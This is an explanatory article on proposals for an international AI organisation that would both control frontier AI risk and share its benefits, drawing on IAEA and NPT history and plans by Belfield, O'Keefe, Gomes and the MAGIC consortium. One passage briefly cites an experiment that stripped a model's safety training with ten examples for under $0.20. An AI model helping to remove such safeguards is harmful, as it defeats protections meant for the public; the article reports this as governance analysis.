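# An international AI organisation to manage risk and spread benefits

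## What a dual mandate is and how the nuclear agency carries one

An international AI organisation with a dual mandate is a proposed body that would limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and spread its benefits to countries that do not build it. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation of 182 member states based in Vienna. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) asked what AI governance could learn from this pairing of promotion and control. Proposals for AI have since taken at least five different forms.

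A dual mandate is a founding duty both to promote a technology, or spread its benefits, and to control its risks. An organisation with a dual mandate would breach its charter if it stopped doing either. Many regulators run training courses, and many aid agencies attach safety conditions to grants, but they could stop without breaching their charters. A national nuclear-safety regulator, by contrast, licenses and inspects reactors but has no duty to supply them. Gavi, the alliance that subsidises vaccines for lower-income countries, does not regulate vaccines. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research and leaves both the rules and the funding to governments.

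The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich defines the IAEA as an agency that shares "nuclear materials, technology, and knowledge while aiming to deter nuclear weapon programs" (quoted in Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024). These two duties appear to conflict, but in *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) she argues that this apparent contradiction was pivotal to the agency's legitimacy and acceptance.

People want an AI organisation to have the same dual mandate for two different reasons. The first is that benefits can be offered as part of a bargain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) takes risk reduction as the main purpose of a treaty and treats shared resources and technology as an incentive for states away from the forefront of AI to sign. The second reason is fairness, since everyone in the world bears some of the risk of AI development and so should have part of the benefit. *Computing Power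 and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out both reasons and gives the Nagoya Protocol, which can be crudely viewed as payment for genetic resources, as an example of a deal. A country that breaks the rules loses its share under a bargain, but its people still have a claim if sharing is a matter of fairness.

### From "Atoms for Peace" to the Statute

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international ownership, but the Soviet Union refused it. By the time US President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly by exploding a series of atomic devices, at least one of them thermonuclear. Eisenhower warned the delegates that the knowledge held by several nations would eventually reach others, "possibly all others".

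Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, hand over part of their stocks of natural uranium and fissionable material to a new agency under the United Nations. These materials could be used for both reactor fuel and bombs. The agency would store and guard this "bank", but its "more important responsibility" would be to find ways of allocating the material to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world".

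In this plan the bank itself was the means of control, because each kilogram of material in it was no longer in an arsenal. Eisenhower called it a "great virtue" that governments could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system, which he expected to cause irritation and suspicion. Later accounts tend to simplify this history. The foreword to Rockwood's *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013), a handbook the agency published, describes the 1953 proposal as one for an organisation that would verify peaceful use, but the speech has no such passage. Fischer's *Looking back* (1987) more precisely treats verification as implicit in the speech and explicit only from the first draft of the agency's Statute in 1954.

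David Fischer served on the preparatory staff in 1957 and then directed the agency's external relations for two decades. He counted four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency, and judged that by 1957 none of them was likely to be carried out soon.

- The agency was to reverse the arms race by drawing down American and Soviet stocks. By late 1954 it was clear that the Soviet Union would reject international custody of its material unless the United States first agreed to disarm.
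- It was to parcel out scarce nuclear fuel. But competitive nuclear power turned out to be much further off than Eisenhower had imagined, and nuclear material was in glut.
- It was to make sure that recipients used the material peacefully. It had no system for doing so and nothing to apply one to, since suppliers sold under bilateral American controls, later under those of the European body Euratom, or under none at all.
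- It was to be the world's clearing house for nuclear information. A UN conference in Geneva in 1955 had already laid bare almost all the secrets.

Two years after the agency was founded, Time magazine reported that it had a headquarters and a staff of 403 but had made only one supply deal, a sale to Japan of three tonnes of natural uranium that Canada had supplied.

The agency partly got around this problem by giving technical assistance to developing countries and promoting radioisotopes, the radioactive forms of elements that doctors, farmers and engineers use. Fischer's remark that the Statute mentions neither field is a little too strong, since Article III authorises the training of scientists and provides for consideration of the needs of "under-developed areas". Still, the help that kept the agency going was not the help its founders had promised, and a list of benefits drafted for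 an AI organisation will probably date quickly too.

A conference approved the IAEA Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. Article II gives the agency two duties. It must try to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" throughout the world. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose".

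Under Article II, the agency's duty to promote covers the whole world, but its duty to control covers only the assistance that it provides, requests or supervises. A country that built a reactor with its own money and engineers therefore owed the agency nothing under that article. Article III also allows the agency to check any arrangement between states if the parties ask it to, or any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks. Everything the IAEA now does as an inspector of whole countries is based on this provision.

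### How the agency works, step by step

*Technical cooperation.* A state that wants help submits a request under Article XI explaining the purpose and extent of its project, and the agency may send experts to examine the project on site. The Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, then considers whether the project is useful and feasible, whether its plans, funds, staff and safety standards are adequate, and whether the state could have found the means elsewhere. It must also consider fair distribution and the special needs of poorer regions. If the Board approves, the state signs an agreement undertaking that the assistance will not further any military purpose and that the project will come under safeguards.

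Safeguards are the declarations, inspections and monitoring by which an agency checks that states use a technology as they promised. In practice, the undertaking to accept safeguards applies less widely than the Statute suggests. Rockwood explains that project agreements include safeguards "where relevant", which in general means projects that supply nuclear material or nuclear facilities, so training would ordinarily not be covered. Article III also forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its help if they are incompatible with the Statute. The agency can therefore insist on peaceful use, but it cannot provide a laboratory in exchange for a state's vote.

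An IAEA member is subject to inspection only if it consents, normally by signing a separate safeguards agreement with the agency, because the safeguards provisions of the Statute are, as Rockwood puts it, "not self-executing." States outside the agency can also sign one. A state may sign because it has received agency assistance, because a treaty requires it to, or because it has asked for safeguards. For agreements required by treaty, the agency has worked since the early 1970s from a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which the Board told the Director General to use as the basis for negotiation.

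*Inspection.* The state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then carry out verification, which means establishing from evidence whether a state (or, in the AI case, perhaps a company) keeps its commitments. According to a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, inspectors examine a facility's design, operating records and operations. They return regularly to collect surveillance recordings and check seals, while remote systems send data to analysts elsewhere. The agency compares all of this with the state's declarations. The Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material under safeguards. The host government may send officials along, provided they do not delay or impede the work. Under Article XII, inspectors must also examine the agency's own operations, to prevent material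 in its custody from being diverted to military use.

The IAEA did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, at the NORA research reactor in Norway. For decades, the conventional view was that the agency could verify only what a state had declared. That view ended after the IAEA uncovered a covert Iraqi weapons programme in 1991 (US Department of Energy, 2021). The Board then concluded that existing agreements already gave the agency the right and the obligation to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

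Inspectors who discover a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board, which is made up of member governments, judges whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".

*Referral.* The Board must then report the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022, and NTI lists Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria among the states the Board has reported. The Council decides how to respond. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 that required Iran to cooperate fully with the agency's investigation, suspend uranium enrichment and stop building a heavy-water reactor. Iran did not meet most of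 these requirements.

If a state does not correct a violation within a reasonable time, the agency's Board may cut or suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has one vote, may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. These are the agency's only penalties of its own, and each takes back something the state had received, so a state that never received much has little to fear from them. AI proposals for conditional access rely on the same kind of penalty, because the organisation would share benefits only with states that accept and keep safety commitments.

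### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A country's duty to forgo nuclear weapons comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, not from the Statute. The treaty, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and every other party promises never to make or acquire such weapons.

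Article III provides a way to verify that promise. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control. This is broader than Article II of the Statute, under which the agency monitors only its own assistance. Article III also bars parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

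In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect the ban on weapons. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to must also help develop peaceful applications, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with regard to the needs of developing areas. To avoid conflict with Article IV, Article III requires safeguards that do not hamper economic or technological development. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

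Article IV of the treaty sets no quantity, price or deadline, so a government that thinks it has received too little cannot show that it was owed a particular reactor. The treaty's ban is also narrower than many people assume. Rockwood notes that it prohibits explosive uses but not all military ones, because several states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. The Statute is stricter and rules out "any military purpose" for the agency's assistance. Article III does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of their own activities. A similar exemption would be awkward for AI, since the states with the most advanced systems are the ones whose systems cause the most concern.

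The IAEA is not a party to the treaty, and the duties fall on different shoulders.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear-weapon states | NPT, Article II |
| To accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material | Non-nuclear-weapon states | NPT, Article III, and each state's agreement with the agency |
| To export to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | All parties | NPT, Article III |
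| To facilitate exchange of peaceful technology | All parties | NPT, Article IV |
| To negotiate on disarmament | All parties | NPT, Article VI |
| To promote and assist peaceful uses | The IAEA | Statute, Articles II and III |
| To inspect under agreements in force | The IAEA | Statute, Article XII, and the agreements |
| To report non-compliance to the Security Council | The IAEA's Board | Statute, Article XII |

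The agency and the treaty also have different members. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the agency but never signed the treaty. According to Roehrlich, the IAEA was mainly a scientific and technical organisation for its first decade, and took on its far-reaching inspection role only once the treaty was in force. A government that copied only the IAEA's Statute for AI would therefore get an organisation that promotes the technology everywhere but inspects only what it has supplied itself. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" generally mean the combination of the Statute, the treaty and the Security Council, which took from 1953 to 1970 to assemble.

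### What an AI organisation could share

The benefits of nuclear technology were fairly definite (fuel, reactors, isotopes and training). The benefits of AI are harder to define, and describing them requires a few terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI systems. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled service without having its weights.

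Benefit sharing means giving countries that do not lead in AI a share of its resources, its systems or the money it earns. The most systematic account, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), identifies three groups of motives behind calls for it. Some people want economic growth and better services in poorer countries, and support for workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it sees fit, without undue outside control. The third group of motives is geopolitical. A leading state may share to win partners and markets, to draw other countries into common safety standards, or to persuade them that they need not race.

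Sharing resources means sharing the compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods that go into AI development. It appeals most to those who care about self-determination, because a country with its own engineers and computing time can build systems in its own languages for its own problems. For example, several states could jointly finance a pool of compute, much as European states fund particle physics at CERN, and developers in poorer countries could apply to use it. But no single input is very useful alone. Chips need people who can program them, and those people may move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

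Sharing access means giving people finished AI systems as applications, interfaces that local firms can build on, or downloadable weights. The main motive is growth and better public services, since a clinic or school can benefit from a model even if no one in the country has trained one. Exporting states also want market share. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, for example, lends to lower-income countries so that they can buy American AI products, though it authorised only about $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023. Price is a barrier in low-income countries, where a year of a standard ChatGPT subscription, at $20 a month in January 2025, cost at least a fifth of average annual income. Unreliable internet access is another barrier, affecting about a third of the world's people.

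Sharing proceeds means passing on money. The motives are again growth and the fear that automation will shift income from workers everywhere to the owners of AI in a few countries. The best-known scheme is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would bind themselves in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a tangible fraction of world economic output. An advantage of money is that recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, including things unrelated to AI. However, the record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income.

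Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly anyway, or unworkable because those who would have to pay for it have no reason to. It may also give more actors dangerous capabilities. Leading states may refuse to share what they regard as strategic assets, and may use what they do share to coerce the recipients.

The forms of benefit also differ in how far a giver can take them back. This matters a great deal if AI is to follow the nuclear model, because the IAEA penalises states by withdrawing benefits. An AI organisation could stop a payment, and it could withdraw cloud computing or structured access within hours. It could not take back a skill from an engineer it had trained, and it would find it practically impossible to recall model weights once they were on other people's machines. A designer who wants leverage will therefore prefer access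 through a controlled service, but this form is the most likely to leave the recipient dependent. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which has planned around promised benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier breaks its word, and that heavy conditions can stop it from building anything of its own. The more firmly an organisation can enforce its safety rules by cutting off access, the less it can offer countries that want to use AI to become self-reliant.

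### Five positions and four questions

Supporters of one agency with both tasks would largely copy the IAEA model. The agency would offer states access to AI and, in return, verify that they keep their safety commitments. Others think that outside inspection comes too late, and want states to build frontier AI together in a jointly owned developer, which would decide how safely to build the systems and who may use them. Some proposals do not fit neatly into one camp. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom the industry serves badly, which could lead towards joint ownership or something closer to an aid programme.

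A third camp would keep separate bodies for risk and benefit, so that neither task undermines the other. A fourth starts from the needs of countries without frontier AI and would focus the organisation on access and development, with risk control either secondary or handled elsewhere. A fifth opposes any global body and holds that national law, agreements among a few leading powers and existing institutions will do better.

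Four questions divide these camps.

1. *Do shared benefits buy restraint?* The answer turns largely on a state's outside option, meaning what it can obtain without joining an agreement. In 1957 a glut of nuclear material left the IAEA with few potential customers, and cheap or free AI models could do the same to a new organisation.
2. *Does sharing the technology spread the danger?* Sharing may speed up proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups, and the answer may not be the same for money, for structured access and for weights.
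3. *Can one organisation both promote and police a technology?* Roehrlich's view that the double role gave the IAEA its legitimacy has to contend with the suspicion that a promoter makes a lenient inspector.
4. *Who would govern the organisation, and by what right?* The IAEA's Statute reserves seats on the Board for the members "most advanced" in atomic technology, and a similar rule for AI would favour the United States and China over nearly everyone whom the benefits are supposed to reach.

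## The case for one AI agency with both tasks

The argument for one agency starts with countries that have no frontier AI. They have little reason to accept rules that only restrain them, but shared benefits would give them a reason. An agency that supplied those benefits could withdraw them, and it would also see how members used them. Each of these four premises needs its own support.

A government with no frontier developer gains little safety by promising not to build dangerous systems, because the danger it faces comes from abroad. Dennis and colleagues see a collective action problem, in which common standards may leave all states better off but each state has a reason to ignore them. They add that states with small AI sectors may stay out altogether if they fear that membership would hold back an industry they hope to build. The leading states cannot simply leave these states out,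 because companies can move to them. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) expects governments to be tempted to loosen their laws to attract capital and talent.

Benefits change this calculation. O'Keefe treats them as compensation for the burdens of regulation, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that past security agreements often offered states clear benefits to get them to join or remain. There is also plenty to offer, since *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI on its present course could shut billions of people out of its benefits. Dennis and colleagues add that a state which trusts a promise of shared gains may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by joining a risky race. But they also cite modelling in which sharing the technology itself narrows the gap with the leader and tempts a lagging state to race. The second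 premise is therefore safer when the benefits shared are money and services rather than know-how.

The third premise requires a benefit that the agency delivers continuously. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation becomes outdated within years or even months. A state that loses access keeps the chips it has but falls behind the frontier. How much this matters to the state will depend on what alternatives it has.

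*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest case for the fourth premise. Gomes argues that if governments restrict AI without offering a supervised alternative, people go on using it where nobody can check. He cites a network, since broken up by the US Department of Justice, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. He thinks subsidised, monitored cloud computing would keep more of this activity where auditors can see it. The evidence shows that people get around bans, but not that smugglers would have chosen a monitored service if offered one. Gomes accepts that some users will evade oversight whatever is on offer.

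The case for giving one agency both tasks is strong when the benefits are computing time and model access, but weak when they are cash. An agency that ran a computing service would see usage records in the course of its ordinary work, and it could restrict a customer without first persuading another organisation to act. A cash payment reveals nothing about what a country is training. A bargain between rich and poor states does not by itself require a single agency, since rich states could pay into a development fund while a separate inspectorate checked on safety, and a treaty could link the two. A single agency might also find it easier to recruit. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that technical experts may prefer an institution with a positive project to one that only polices, and an AI agency would need such people to keep up with the technology.

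Law and Ho started from the IAEA's early history but did not recommend copying the agency. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history in this way and lists theirs among several warning that software that changes quickly and is widely distributed is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that no single existing institution is suitable for direct replication. Belfield's plan is largely an attempt to get around the problem of monitoring software.

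### Belfield's International AI Agency

In September 2024, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an International AI Agency with three tasks taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): developing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research, access and benefit sharing. He also borrows the wording of Article II of the IAEA Statute, but gives his agency a much broader duty. The IAEA's duty covers only its own assistance, whereas Belfield's agency would have to ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner".

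The agency would look only at training runs above a compute threshold, which would exclude most AI. Belfield puts the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and expects it to rise over time. He estimates that international governance could then focus on the five to ten biggest companies. The threshold uses compute as a proxy for danger because regulators often find out what a system can do only after its developer has trained it.

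This focus on training is also Belfield's answer to the objection about software. Training a model requires enormous, visible sites, even though the finished model is intangible. He projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. He admits the plan would be "much less motivating" if bigger runs stopped producing better models, or if developers found ways to train with far less compute or across scattered sites.

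The checks would follow a training run from start to finish.

- *Before the run*, the company notifies its government, explains how it will protect the model weights from theft, and submits a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators might later require companies to wait for approval.
- *During the run*, the largest data centres send auditors anonymised reports of how heavily their chips are working. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Testers could examine the model while it is still in training.
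- *After the run*, independent bodies test the model before release. If the results are poor, regulators could demand more tests, stronger protections or further training.

National regulators would carry out most of this work. The agency would align their rules and check that companies and data centres in each member state followed them. Belfield contrasts this with the International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the international aviation body does, though he sees this as a difference of degree.

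He does not expect governments to found the agency in one go. It would grow in five stages.

1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, evaluate a new generation of systems. Belfield expected this to happen during 2025.
2. The institutes exchange data, staff and methods through their international network.
3. Governments use the regular AI summits to agree on levels of risk and on what companies must do at each level. A permanent secretariat could follow up between meetings.
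4. Monitoring begins with paperwork, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised and kept to them. Remote cryptographic checks come later.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering.

Belfield stresses that inspection would be a distant goal, as it was for the IAEA, and that inspectors would have to protect trade secrets. He notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing its own.

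Benefit sharing is the least developed part of the plan. Belfield mentions training, help with compute infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for public goods, but he gives no amounts and doesn't say who would pay. When discussing the third stage, he welcomes three proposals from the head of the 2025 French AI summit: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing in developing countries, and a world AI organisation to set binding standards. None of the five stages is devoted to sharing benefits. An agency that grew in this order would inspect first and help later, the reverse of the IAEA's history. This is a weakness if countries without frontier AI join mainly for the benefits.

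### An "NPT for AI"

The stronger incentive in Belfield's plan comes from a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. Belfield models this on the export rule in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a state returned to compliance, the members could reassess and let it buy again.

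The agreement would need few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps in making these chips. Belfield thinks they would join partly out of fear of a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules. The restriction would also be narrow. He and his colleagues estimate that it would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

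This treaty would also come in stages. Chipmakers and the large cloud companies would first give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners in a registry, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from only six companies. A chain of custody and random audits would then show who had last held a missing chip. Later chips would have built-in security features. An auditor could estimate a chip's location from how long it took to respond to a signal, and a chip might slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed permit. Members would use access to chips to enforce the agency's safeguards only in the last stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that the mechanisms this and similar plans depend on do not yet exist in a form fit for governance.

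A state that joined the agreement and complied with it would be allowed to buy chips. Article IV of the nuclear treaty goes further, at least on paper, by also promising help. Permission to buy would be worth a great deal to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield expects to resent the controls, but very little to a country that could not afford the chips. For such a country, the value of the bargain would depend on the agency's own benefit programme, which Belfield leaves vague.

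He also doubts that China would take part. Including every leading AI state would reduce the risk that one undercuts the others, but he expects general hostility, Chinese objections to American export controls and Western fear of espionage to make that difficult. He thinks the agency is more likely to be a group of American allies, some of whom might also build frontier AI together in a US-led partnership. He concedes that critics could attack the chips agreement, like the nuclear treaty, for unfairly dividing states into those allowed to hold a dangerous capability and those that are not.

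### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, accepts that such an organisation would begin as a club. In his proposal, the core would be the United States and its democratic allies, which by his figures contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they agreed to regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep high-risk systems from non-members.

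O'Keefe says more than Belfield about what members would get. States that stand to gain most from AI would have to pay for programmes aimed especially at members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training, and cash. He wants the likely recipients "in the driver's seat" from the beginning in deciding what would make an attractive offer, because some of them feel the IAEA's programmes fell short and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

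He is more modest about control, and doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Instead, the organisation would publish standards that members wrote into their own laws, and its experts would inspect or evaluate the results. Members would also review one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would use their intelligence services and diplomacy as well. A state that failed to comply would risk being expelled and so losing frontier hardware and software.

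O'Keefe also notes that under any conditional offer, a state might join, collect chips or model weights, and then leave with them. The benefits must therefore strengthen the recipient but give it little advantage if it defects. He does not claim to know how to design such benefits. He adds that the arrangement works best while private companies do most frontier development, since governments may find it harder to police their own projects. He also says it would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry while still outside it.

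American policy since then suggests how a supplier might use its position. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power that many could buy, but it withdrew the rule in May. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, urged the administration to keep some form of tiers and to use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". In August 2025, as Gomes reports, the government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Washington was clearly using access to chips to bargain for influence and income, so a prospective member of Chips for Peace would want some assurance that the club would cut it off only for breaking safety rules.

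### The 2026 scheme

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries cannot train a frontier model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are therefore among the few ways they can get AI that they control. He would let these models circulate but would supervise the computers that train and run them.

The supervision depends on attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed record of a fact about its work. Gomes proposes three initial rules. Chips would log every training run above a set threshold. The most capable models could run only on registered installations, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies. Governed chips would check in with an oversight authority at regular intervals, and a chip that missed its check-in would lose some capabilities but would not shut down.

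A multilateral body would use these records roughly as the IAEA uses the operating records of a nuclear plant. For each member it would verify the total training compute used, the type and size of the models, the completion of safety tests before release, and any declared limits on where and for what purpose the models may run. Four things would trigger closer scrutiny:

- patterns of computing that do not fit the declared work;
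- credible reports from outsiders of a breach;
- failure to submit a scheduled attestation report;
- a training run above an internationally agreed size.

After a first breach, a state would have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. If the breach continued, the oversight body would suspend the state's certification, which would restrict its connection to other governed infrastructure. The oversight body would refer serious or repeated violations to a multilateral enforcement body, as the IAEA's Board refers cases to the Security Council. Other states might then impose export controls and shut the offender out of "governed compute pools". Gomes specifies that the oversight body could not impose export controls itself.

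He says much less about the pools than about the penalties. He suggests that development banks or special funds could pay for governed chips in health services, farming advice and schools, and he quotes the idea that several states could build large computing facilities for the Global South. But he does not settle who would own a pool, how large it would be or how members would divide the computing time. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would verify compliance, so that wealthy countries did not do all the checking. Chipmakers would have a commercial reason to cooperate, because they could sell governed chips in more countries.

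### A member that stops reporting

Suppose a middle-income country joins this scheme. It receives 2,000 subsidised chips for a public data centre and some hours on a shared pool. Its health ministry declares one project, adapting an open-weight model to two local languages for use in the country's clinics, and agrees to report every three months. The quantities and dates are invented, since Gomes gives none, but the order of events follows his proposal.

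| Month | What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state joins and declares its project | It receives certification, chips and pool time |
| 3 and 6 | Signed reports match the declaration | Routine checks continue |
| 9 | No report arrives and the chips miss their check-in | The chips lose some capabilities; the body opens closer scrutiny and orders the state to put matters right |
| 12 | A second report is missing | The body suspends certification and restricts the data centre's connection to governed infrastructure |
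| 15 | A third report is missing | The body refers the case; other states may stop chip exports and close the pool |

At month 9 nobody knows whether the country has a broken network connection or is hiding something. Gomes prefers a partial restriction to a shutdown because it lets the clinics keep working in either case. He would also let officials renew licences by physical delivery for chips that are often offline. If the fault is innocent, the ministry hands over the missing logs, inspectors compare them with the declared project, and the matter ends.

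If the country is hiding something, the timetable matters more than how severe the final penalty is. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train. A training run that began just after the report in month 6 could continue for half a year before the body suspended certification, and for nine months before it referred the case. Only the automatic restriction on the chips would take effect sooner, if engineers can make it work reliably.

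A cluster of 2,000 chips is in any case far too small to train a frontier model. The more likely danger is that someone removes the safety training from an existing model. Gomes himself cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. A job that small would fall below any threshold for logging, so the country could run it and still file every report on time.

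By month 15 the country has lost its pool time and probably its supply of new chips. It still has its engineers, its older hardware and the adapted model, a small version of which could run on ordinary servers. The penalty mostly affects the health ministry's future plans, even if the army committed the breach. Before ending the country's access to the pool, governments would have to decide whether to cut off a health project to punish a defence ministry. An agency with both mandates would have to weigh its duty to spread benefits against its duty to manage risk.

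## The case for jointly owned AI development

Inspectors usually learn of a breach after it has begun, so supporters of joint ownership would have the international organisation own the technology. Governments considered this arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946 but later settled for an inspection agency.

### The Atomic Development Authority

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946), now known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, advised the US State Department on how to prevent atomic war. It dismissed a simple treaty against atomic weapons as unrealistic and held that international inspection could not make one safe, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. If nations ran such plants, inspectors would have to judge each operator's intentions, and rival governments would still suspect one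 another whatever the inspectors found.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world and keep searching for new ones. It would also run the plants that could produce bomb material, leaving safer work, such as research with small reactors, to governments and companies. A government that opened its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be in breach, and nobody would have to prove what it meant to do with the product. The consultants conceded that their plan would end the American monopoly sooner, because the United States would have to hand over its knowledge and eventually some of its installations.

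The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan*, kept the provision for "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous activities and added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

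The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. The two governments disagreed mainly about the order of events. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project. A better timetable probably would not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. At the end of the year the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American proposal by ten votes to none,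 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposal went no further without Soviet consent.

The Baruch Plan would have required the leading country to give up its nuclear monopoly and its main rival to give up the chance to catch up. A worldwide AI monopoly would need the same two concessions.

### From a world monopoly to a buyers' club

The AI proposal closest to the Baruch Plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of computing. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger training runs, and would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The suggested ceiling of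 10^24 arithmetic operations was low even in 2023, since by Belfield's figures OpenAI's GPT-4 had already taken about twenty times as much.

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and would build stronger models only after proving the initial ones safe. Members would first receive scientific results, for example from narrow systems designed for medicine, because sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. If the consortium later built general systems it could control, members could deploy them and divide the profits.

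Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would accept such a moratorium. They admit that opening the project to every country conflicts with keeping it secure, and suggest that many states could join the moratorium while only a few took part in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust a laboratory where they had no staff.

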